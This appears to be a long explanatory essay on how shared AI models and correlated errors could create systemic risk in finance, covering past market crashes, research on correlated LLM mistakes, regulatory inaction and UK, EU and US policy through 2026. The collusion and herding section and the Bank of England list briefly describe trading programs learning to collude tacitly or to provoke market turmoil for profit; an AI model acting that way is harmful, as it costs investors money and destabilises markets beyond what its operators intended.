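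Rules meant to make each bank safer can also endanger the system. Zhou (2010), in *Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?*, models a financial system with and without a capital requirement. The requirement makes each institution take less risk but links the institutions more closely, so it could either raise or lower the risk to the system as a whole.

### Two firms choosing an AI model

Suppose AI model A fails badly in 4% of years and model B in 5%, independently of each other. If two firms both choose A because it is safer, they will fail together in 4% of years. If one of them used B instead, both would fail in only 0.2% of years (0.04 × 0.05), and exactly one would fail in 8.6%.

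If a single failure costs society 1 and a double failure costs 100, the expected yearly costs are:

- both firms use A: 0.04 × 100 = 4
- one uses A and the other B: 0.086 × 1 + 0.002 × 100 ≈ 0.29

The firm that switches to B cuts society's expected cost by more than 90% but raises its own chance of failure from 4% to 5%, so each firm would rather the other switched. Better testing of the models wouldn't help, because the tests would correctly show that A is more reliable.

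In this example, using different models is better as long as a double failure costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a single one. The size of the benefit depends heavily on whether the models fail independently. If B also failed in half the years when A failed, the expected cost would be about 2 instead of 0.29.

Computer scientists call it an algorithmic monoculture when many firms rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it as showing that a scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. Finance has had at least one episode that looks similar.

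### The quant funds of August 2007

From 6 to 9 August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. They were "quant" funds, which use statistical rules to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. Many balanced the two kinds of bet so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them. Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, cite press reports that one Highbridge fund had lost 18% by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

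"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" suggests that one or more large funds had to sell quickly to raise cash or reduce their debts, probably because of losses in an unrelated market. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, forcing those funds to sell too, which led to further losses and sales. Being well protected against a fall in the whole market did not protect a fund from sales by similar funds. Rothman, a bank analyst, concluded that the funds' risk models had understated the danger because they left out the possibility of quants "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

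Khandani and Lo couldn't see what the funds held, so they used public records of about 805 million trades to simulate typical strategies. One simple strategy, buying shares that had just fallen and selling those that had just risen, made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They also found two bursts of selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August. The strategies rebounded strongly on 10 August, as one would expect if forced sales had caused the losses and then stopped.

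They call their conclusions speculative and tentative. In an earlier paper they had assumed that at least the people directly involved knew what had happened, but by this one they had come to doubt it. The funds followed rules that people had chosen, so the episode is evidence about similar strategies in general more than about AI. Lo later blamed synchronised losses among AI models for the market fall of March 2020, but the start of a pandemic gave all investors a reason to sell, whether or not they used AI.

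### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. About 8,000 securities and funds lost as much as 15%, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The staffs traced the start of the crash to a single investor, which Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Investors were already nervous about European government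 debt. According to CNNMoney (2010), high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts sold and then began selling as well.

A program that sells in proportion to trading volume works well if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. Suppose it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders start passing the same contracts back and forth, volume might double and the program would sell 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared. Each program is doing what its owner intended, but together they push the price down faster.

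The staffs could therefore identify a trigger, but not how much each trader's program contributed to the fall. The two commissions took no position on the staffs' findings, and Euromoney reported that some people in the markets were unconvinced. When regulators investigated a sudden swing in the price of US government debt on 15 October 2014, they found no clear, single cause, even though they had data on individual participants' trades.

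Safeguards can contribute to systemic risk. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, cites research on stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. One firm's order limits its losses, but the sale may lower the price enough to trigger other firms' orders, which lower it further. She also quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board that firms that no longer trust their AI systems might all switch them off at once. That would be prudent for each firm, but it could leave the market without enough buyers.

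### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Firms could avoid monoculture by buying from different developers, but only if the developers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

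In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Firms generally want the most accurate model, so competition among developers may protect them less from shared mistakes than the number of brands suggests.

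Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any recruiter would reject, so the 20% isn't a measure of unfair exclusion. They also mention earlier theoretical work in which a shared model helps applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from.

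Using several copies of the same model adds very little to the forecast of one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the usual formula, n forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5. The ten together got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference well within the margin of error.

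Some of the high correlations in this literature are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which raises the correlation because the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happened, two people who typed in random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The models' judgments may well be similar, but this figure alone doesn't establish it. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

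*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on what they would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and half of the questions are hard. Even if the models have nothing in common except the questions, both will be wrong on 13% of them. A researcher who ignored difficulty would expect only 9%, because each model is wrong 30% of the time.

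13% is still the relevant number for a bank supervisor, because the losses coincide whatever the reason. But the remedy depends on the reason. If two lenders misjudge the same borrowers because their models share training data, one of them can look for a different model. If those borrowers are hard for anyone to judge, a different model won't help much, and the lenders need more capital or less exposure. These tests all use exam questions, CVs or forecasts, so they don't show how often models would cause large losses at the same time.

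### Collusion and herding

Trading programs can also settle into harmful behaviour by responding to each other. Svetlova cites a World Economic Forum report on how AI systems could learn by themselves to collude. Suppose two programs sell the same share, and each can add a wide or a narrow margin to the price. Each program earns 10 a day if both margins are wide and 5 if both are narrow. A program that narrows its margin alone takes all the customers and earns 15 that day, but its rival matches it from the next day on, and both then earn 5 a day instead of 10.

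After three days, the program that cut its margin has earned 25 instead of 30, and it falls further behind every day. A program that learns by trial and error could therefore settle on a wide margin, even though nobody told it to cooperate and it never communicated with its rival. Competition law would be hard to apply here because it usually depends on finding an agreement. In this invented example, the collusion costs investors money but doesn't cause a crash. Svetlova thinks collusion could also cause severe price swings.

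Herding, in which traders all move in the same direction, is a more direct threat to stability. Svetlova writes that it could happen if a few suppliers provide most of the algorithms and data, or if successful methods spread as employees change jobs and firms copy their competitors. She treats both as hypotheses that still need to be tested against data.

Traders can also act alike without copying each other, if their models process the same news and company accounts and make the same errors. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found make this more plausible.

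### What authorities worry about and how much AI decides

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) sets out four areas of concern:

- Banks and insurers may rely on models with the same flaw in deciding whom to lend to or insure, and so misprice the same risks. The Bank compares this to the collective mispricing of risk before 2008.
- Traders may use AI that leads them to take similar positions and sell together under stress. A program might even learn that it profits from turmoil and act to bring it about.
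- Many firms may depend on a few AI suppliers, so that one outage interrupts payments and other services everywhere. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did something similar in July 2024.
- Attackers may use AI against financial firms, or exploit a weakness in a model that many of them share.

The Bank also thought AI could make markets more stable, for instance by helping firms manage their risks or letting investment managers offer more varied portfolios.

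*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, dependence on a small number of providers second, and the use of similar models third. Speed, which gets much of the attention in discussions of flash crashes, comes fifth. The ranking rests on expert judgement, and the report acknowledges that the most discussed uses of AI may not be the most likely to cause a crisis. It also points out that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors, and that current rules mostly protect individuals and may do too little about systemic risk.

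Most of these dangers require firms to give AI real authority, and by 2024 they appear to have given it little. In the survey of British financial firms that year, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The Bank of England found that lenders were still at an early stage of using AI to manage credit risk. Autonomous AI trading did not appear to be widespread, and trading firms that used neural networks mostly kept them within fixed rules, with a person involved. These firms also tended to build their own models, which should make them less alike than if they had all bought the same one.

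Insurers had gone further, using AI widely to set prices and decide which risks to accept, so a shared error seems more plausible there than in autonomous trading. The 2% is also a share of uses rather than money, so one autonomous program with a large trading account could matter more than fifty that sort emails. AI agents have become far more capable since 2024, so the figures may be well out of date. A firm can also depend on a model without giving it formal authority, if the employee who is supposed to check its recommendations nearly always accepts them.

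### Harm without a culprit

When harm arises in this way, it is hard to say who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Svetlova explains that people usually assign responsibility by asking whether somebody intended the harm, knew how they were contributing to it and could have prevented it. In a systemic failure, there may be nobody who meets any of these conditions. A stock market crash in New York can cost a Spanish farmer his income, though no trader meant to hurt him or could have known that he was at risk.

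The two-model example shows how one firm's contribution to systemic risk can seem to be zero. Suppose a hundred firms use model A, and the system breaks down if more than 60 firms fail at once. It therefore breaks down in 4% of years. If firms switch to B one at a time, the first 39 switches leave that probability unchanged, and the fortieth reduces it to 0.2%. Each of the first 39 firms could truthfully have said that its own switch would make no difference, but the fortieth switch reduces the risk only because the other 39 firms have already switched.

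Svetlova argues that this gives systemic harm low "moral salience", meaning that people don't notice their decision has a moral side. The programmer doesn't know whether the program adds to the danger, who might suffer, or when. AI makes this worse, because its users may not understand their own model, let alone how it interacts with other firms' models. Opinions on who is to blame range from nobody to everybody, and neither answer gives a particular firm much reason to act. This is a better argument that distributed responsibility leads to neglect than the 2019 paper gave for the same claim, but it is philosophical, and Svetlova doesn't test whether programmers or traders think this way.

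Svetlova proposes an "ethics of complexity", which judges individual acts and also the relationships between people and programs. On this view, nobody can fully understand a complex market, so the question is what a firm could reasonably be expected to know. Because one firm can't see the whole system, she would make an intermediary, such as a professional association, responsible for investigating it. It would study which programs copy or react to each other, consult the people affected and be open about what nobody can know.

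In the example with a hundred firms, such a body could discover that they all use A and tell them that 40 need to switch. Firms could no longer plead ignorance, and refusing to tell the intermediary which model they use would become a recognisable fault. But the intermediary would need data that regulators have struggled to obtain, and even detailed trading records didn't reveal a clear cause for the 2014 swing.

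Even if every firm had perfect information, somebody would have to decide which 40 should accept a 5% chance of failure instead of 4%. Every firm would prefer to be among the 60 that keep A. An ethical code might persuade some to switch, particularly if the sacrifice is small, but a competitor that ignored the code would have the more reliable model. Svetlova's proposal addresses firms' ignorance much better than their incentives, and both problems have to be solved in this example.

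She doesn't expect the law to fill the gap, because it has to impose duties on individual firms and so can't take a fully systemic view. That seems too pessimistic, since a rule for one firm can depend on the danger that firm poses to others, as capital surcharges on systemically important banks do. A regulator could in principle charge firms for using the most common model, or pay some of them to use another. It would need to know which models the firms use and how often those models fail together, but it wouldn't need to prove that any firm had done wrong.

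## Why public authorities act late

A regulator with the power to charge firms for endangering the system still has to use that power before anything goes wrong. Authorities tend to put such decisions off, because people can see the cost of prevention now and may never see the benefit. Central bankers and economists call this inaction bias. The bias matters for AI because governments and regulators are the main bodies that could make every firm hold back at once.

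### What an official gains from prevention

Suppose a rule would cost a country's banks 1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a crisis costing 100 billion from 4% to 2%. It would save 2 billion a year on average, twice what it costs. The official who has to introduce it will be in office for five years.

The banks know they will pay for the rule, so they object at once. The people who would lose their jobs in a crisis don't know it will be them, so they don't lobby for the rule. The official has an 82% chance of getting through five years with no crisis without the rule, and a 90% chance with it. The rule has only about a 9% chance of preventing a crisis during the official's term. Even if it does, nobody will know, and the banks may cite the calm as proof that the rule was unnecessary.

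An official who thought only about their own career would not introduce the rule unless presiding over a crisis would hurt that career at least 11 times as much as a fight with the banks. A crisis may not hurt it that much, since the official can share the blame with bankers, predecessors and foreign regulators who also missed the danger.

Officials sometimes get credit for prevention. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly blocked an application to sell the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence for its safety was too weak. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal. Americans could see what she had prevented because it had happened elsewhere. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency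 objected, so she had to keep objecting. But the company at least had to apply before selling the drug, whereas companies can usually launch a financial product or an AI model without applying to anyone.

### Voters, mandates and bank capital

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared the votes of American counties in presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

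That is a high estimate. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2005), a study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated that federal grants saved about $4 for every dollar spent. Even at $4, politicians were passing up a very good investment, and voters gave them little reason to do otherwise. Floods and storms are common enough for researchers to estimate such a return, but nobody can yet estimate one for AI's systemic risks.

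Central bankers don't need votes, but their mandates limit how far ahead they look. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made this argument about climate change in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a 2015 speech to the insurance market Lloyd's of London. He said the worst effects would come too late to concern most businesses, politicians and central banks. Monetary policy covers the next two or three years, and financial stability policy about a decade. By the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might already be too late to act. Among the risks of AI, a run started by trading programs could easily happen within that decade, but the gradual loss of human influence over institutions might take longer, and most of it would fall outside a central bank's mandate.

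Supervisors' record before 2020 is mixed evidence for inaction bias. In 2010 international standard-setters agreed on a countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up in a credit boom and can use in a slump. Under the guiding formula, the buffer is zero if lending relative to GDP is no more than 2 percentage points above its long-run trend. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. National authorities can depart from the formula.

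When the pandemic arrived in early 2020, many countries had no buffer to release. The United States had never set one above zero. Germany had chosen 0.25%, starting in July 2020, and cancelled it before it took effect. Britain was at 1% and had planned to reach 2% by the end of the year. The formula caused some of this delay. Lending had been so high before 2008 that in many countries it stayed below its trend for years afterwards, so the formula kept giving a buffer of zero.

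Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang, in *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020), found that countries were more likely to use the buffer if they had a financial stability committee with strong powers and few member agencies. Elections made no significant difference, which is evidence against explaining delay simply by politicians' fear of voters. However, *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (2019), Karsten Müller's study of 221 elections in 58 countries, found that during economic expansions authorities were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit when an election was approaching. The results may differ because voters notice when a bank refuses them a mortgage, but hardly any know their bank's capital ratio.

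### The derivatives dispute of 1998

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to pay. In the 1990s banks traded more and more of them privately, or "over the counter", instead of on exchanges. Brooksley Born became chair of the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in 1996. She worried that no authority could see how much risk was building up. In a document published on 7 May 1998, the CFTC asked whether these markets needed new rules, but didn't propose any.

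The same day, Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". They doubted that the CFTC had authority over many of these contracts, and they feared that its questions would create legal uncertainty. Under American law, a futures contract traded off an exchange could be unenforceable. If courts treated private derivatives as futures, anyone losing money on one might be able to refuse to pay. The worry was reasonable, but Congress could have dealt with it by confirming that existing contracts were valid while the CFTC continued its inquiry. Greenspan went further, telling Congress that professionals trading privately with each other didn't need this kind of regulation.

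That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. With less than $5 billion of its own money, it held about $125 billion of securities, as well as derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly failure. In October Congress barred the CFTC for about six months from making new rules on over-the-counter derivatives. Born left in June 1999. Later that year the same group of agencies, with a new chair at the CFTC, recommended excluding most of these contracts from the CFTC's oversight, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act excluded them in December 2000.

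*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. Face value greatly exaggerates what the parties could lose, but the contracts' market value also grew, from about $3 trillion to $20 trillion. The insurer AIG had sold so much protection on mortgage securities through derivatives that it needed a government rescue. The commission's majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The four Republican commissioners dissented from the report.

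It is hard to know whether Born would have prevented any of this. The market for derivatives that insure against default was still small in 1998, and her questions might have led to rules that didn't cover them. Inaction bias also explains only part of the episode. Her opponents could point to an immediate cost, while she could only warn of a disaster that might not happen. But they moved within hours to stop her rather than putting off a decision, and Congress then passed a law to block regulation. The banks' lobbying and a belief that the market could regulate itself explain that better than an official's wish for a quiet term in office. The hedge fund's near-failure didn't change her opponents' minds, perhaps because taxpayers lost nothing.

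### What the International Monetary Fund missed

An authority can also fail to act because it doesn't see the danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a report by the International Monetary Fund's independent evaluation office, found that the IMF gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. It had often praised American and British finance and recommended similar practices to other countries. In Iceland, banks' assets grew from about the size of the economy in 2003 to almost ten times its size in 2007. The IMF's report on Iceland that year called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable".

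The evaluators blamed groupthink and a general belief that large, rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Economists who studied economies and those who studied financial markets worked in separate departments and rarely combined what they knew. Some staff thought strong dissent could ruin their careers. Rajan's 2005 warning about tail risks had little influence on the IMF's main publications, even though he was its chief economist. The evaluators thought political pressure might have played a part but gave it less weight.

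The findings suggest a weakness in relying on an official body to raise the alarm, because its staff may know about a danger for years without the institution treating it as one. However, hindsight makes it easy for evaluators to find the warnings that mattered, and most other forecasters missed the crisis too.

### The British dispute over "wait and see"

The Bank of England can hardly say it hasn't seen the danger in AI, because it published its own analysis of how AI might threaten financial stability in April 2025. Members of Parliament accuse it of seeing the danger and doing too little about it. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), which MPs published on 20 January, concluded that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee recommended that:

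- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on when senior managers are accountable for the harm it causes;
- the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests, which estimate how firms would fare in a severe hypothetical scenario, to prepare them for market shocks driven by AI;
- the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, so that financial regulators could oversee the services they provide.

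A committee of MPs can't compel anyone to act. This one was particularly critical of the Treasury, which had been able to designate suppliers for more than a year but hadn't designated any. The FCA had already resisted writing AI-specific rules because the technology was changing so fast, according to National Technology News' *Regulators failing to protect UK from AI risks in finance, warn MPs*.

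Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on 1 April. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) described a long programme of work. In 2023 the Bank had issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI models. It was consulting with firms and outside experts, analysing scenarios for the economy, and working with foreign authorities to run simulations to test whether AI agents trading in the same market would herd. It had also contributed to two severe cyberattack scenarios that firms could use in their own tests.

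Her main argument was that the evidence suggested financial firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in ways that would threaten the system. She said the Bank would keep watching and would "not hesitate to act when justified". Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises a similar reply from the Treasury, which said that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI.

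The letter shows that the Bank had been active, but nearly everything on Breeden's list is a way of learning about AI or advising firms about it. The committee could accept all of it and still say that the Bank was waiting. Breeden also wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", but the Bank's main survey of AI use in finance comes out only every two years. She added that the industry had welcomed the Bank's flexible approach, which is weak support for it because banks would have to pay for stricter rules.

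### What Britain had done by December 2026

The FCA met its deadline, publishing 20 short case studies of good and poor practice on 19 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) traces them to a commitment the FCA had made in response to the committee. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had started using AI tools before deciding how to oversee them, so nobody knew whom to tell when problems emerged. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance creates no new regulatory expectations.

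The FCA's guidance touches on systemic risk. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how much they depend on particular suppliers, including on a single model. A bank that did this would learn how dependent it is, but not how many of its competitors rely on the same model.

The UK Treasury designated its first critical third parties in July: the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply data, software and payment services, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The regulators can demand information from these companies and set and enforce rules for them, but only for the services on which the financial system depends. The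 first designations came a year and a half after the regime took effect in January 2025. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* counts 19 designations under the EU's equivalent law by July.

None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, so the British regime may indirectly cover some of firms' dependence on AI. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the July decisions but said the government might have to designate specific AI companies as their use grew. This may soon be necessary, since a survey by the Bank and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party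 AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Stress testing has moved most slowly. In October the Bank was still considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November it said its 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test covers cyberattacks and the loss of services, but the committee had asked about market shocks, such as many trading programs selling together. A bank could recover quickly from a cyberattack and still be unprepared for a market shock.

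By December, the authorities had met one recommendation, met much of another and planned something related to the third. The committee did not prompt all of this, since the Treasury was already gathering evidence on suppliers in December 2025. None of these measures had limited what a bank may do with AI. In September, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, defended putting understanding and testing before regulation. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns* quotes him as writing that a more formal framework might emerge, but that regulation was not "the right place to start". He also said that the pace of testing "must accelerate", according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

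Supervisors elsewhere became more active after the summer's incidents too. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from 13 October based on six unnamed people, describes three different approaches:

- American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models, what limits they put on AI agents and how they would shut them down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.
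- British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to consider backup systems entirely separate from their main ones. These are expensive, and the authorities intended to work with the industry instead of imposing new requirements.
- The European Central Bank had set a deadline. In July it gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against cyberattacks that use AI.

Some European supervisors feared serious disruption in financial markets sooner than they had expected. In April Breeden had described systemic use of advanced AI as still to come. The two statements concern partly different dangers, since a criminal can use AI to attack a bank that uses none. But most of the urgency was about attacks, which had just been in the news, and much less was about banks sharing the same model.

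### Postponement in Europe and voluntary rules in America

The European Union passed binding rules on AI, then delayed some of them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who gets a loan. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025.

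The European Commission said the rules were delayed because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late and some member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. It also wanted to reduce costs for European business. The late standards were a real problem, since a bank can't test its credit model against a standard that nobody has written. But public authorities caused part of the delay themselves, and the people the rules protect now have to wait for that protection.

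From December 2026, the same law bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people or child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers moved quickly on a harm with identifiable victims while postponing duties whose benefits are harder to see. Inaction bias would predict this, although a ban on one kind of image is also much easier to write than a standard for credit models.

The US government has preferred voluntary promises from AI companies to binding rules. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump cited growth as his reason for avoiding stricter rules. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, and days earlier he had said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

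A voluntary agreement is quick to make, and companies can change it as they learn. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried a voluntary programme with similar aims. From 2004 it supervised the five largest American investment banks, which could join or leave as they wished. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to other banks. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme that month, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". The SEC's inspector general had just criticised how Cox's staff ran the programme, which gave him a reason to blame its design instead. A mandatory programme with the same supervisors might also have failed.

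### The case for waiting

Officials may be right to delay, because an early rule can address the wrong problem. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out the following year, while lawmakers were still negotiating. They had to add new rules for the technology that now worried them most. If they had passed the draft quickly, they would have needed to amend it almost at once.

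Regulatory caution can also harm consumers. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), Jerry Hausman estimated that American regulators had cost consumers billions of dollars a year by delaying voicemail and mobile phones. Hardly anyone complained at the time, because people don't miss a service they have never used. The benefits of a product that never appears are as hard to see as those of preventing a disaster, and a regulator can neglect either. In AI, though, large companies have a strong financial interest in arguing for new products, and nobody has a comparable interest in preventing a disaster.

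The best argument for waiting is that regulators will know more later. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A rule today would prevent all the harm but give up benefits worth 10. If the regulator waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, and if so it can fix the problem with a total loss of 30, including the harm done in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with a certain loss of 10 from acting now, so the regulator should wait, even though acting now would be much better than never acting.

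In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling technology that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its harms will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

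Collingridge's point is that the cost of a late fix, 30 in the example, rises over time. If it reaches 60, waiting costs 12 on average and the regulator should act now. The regulator may also notice the danger too late. If it has only an even chance of noticing before the technology does its full damage of 100, waiting costs 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100) = 13, even if a late fix still costs only 30. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether control stays affordable and whether someone is actually investigating the risks.

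US policy on over-the-counter derivatives failed on both counts, because the market grew sevenfold after the 2000 law and Congress had stopped the regulator that was trying to learn about it. Breeden's reply to the committee is much stronger on the second count, because the Bank is actively investigating. It is weaker on the first, because it doesn't discuss how hard it would be for banks to give up an AI model once they have built their lending or payments around it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, that difficulty is the main reason to adopt a dangerous technology slowly.

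The evidence doesn't settle how early to regulate AI in finance. An authority that thinks the danger is unlikely and expects to be able to reverse course can reasonably delay strict rules. But it has no good reason to assume that waiting alone will produce the information it needs. The Financial Stability Board's members still lacked basic data on AI in late 2025, even though banks had been using it for years.

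Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, and looking hard for signs that they are. Some preventive measures make correction cheaper without holding back much useful AI. According to the Reuters story in Khaleej Times, supervisors were asking euro zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch the systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Significant gaps remained at some firms. A bank that can do these things will find any later rule cheaper to follow, but it will have to pay for that ability now.

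## How finance tried to correct the neglect after 2008

Inaction bias weakens after a disaster, because people can see the harm done by inaction. In the decade after 2008, governments and regulators rewrote the rules for banks, and most of their reforms address one of the causes of neglect described so far. Regulators express many of the requirements as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a bank's riskier assets count for more.

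| Reform | What it was meant to correct | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | Managers ignore rare losses | US scenario for 2025: unemployment of 10%, house prices down 33% |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Reserves shrink during a long calm | 0–2.5% of risk-weighted assets |
| Deferred pay and clawback | Managers keep gains and escape later losses | UK, for senior managers until 2025: seven years' deferral, clawback for up to ten |
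| Loss-absorbing debt | Lenders expect a government rescue | Capital and such debt of at least 18% of risk-weighted assets |
| Surcharge on systemically important banks | A large bank's failure harms others | 1–3.5% of risk-weighted assets |
| Macroprudential bodies | Nobody has to look at the whole system | Powers differ by country |

### Making banks plan for rare losses

Supervisors in the United States use stress test results directly in setting banks' capital requirements. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% of risk-weighted assets to 8.5% in the test's scenario, the bank has to hold at least 3.5 percentage points more than the 4.5% minimum, plus enough to cover a year of planned dividends.

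Lehman's analysts gave their meltdown scenario such a low probability that it barely changed their average forecast. Under a stress test, a bank needs enough capital to survive such a scenario, however unlikely its managers think it is.

The first big stress test, in 2009, gave investors information they badly wanted. The Federal Reserve and other American regulators examined 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The government had promised to supply the money if investors wouldn't, so the promise may have calmed investors as much as the test did.

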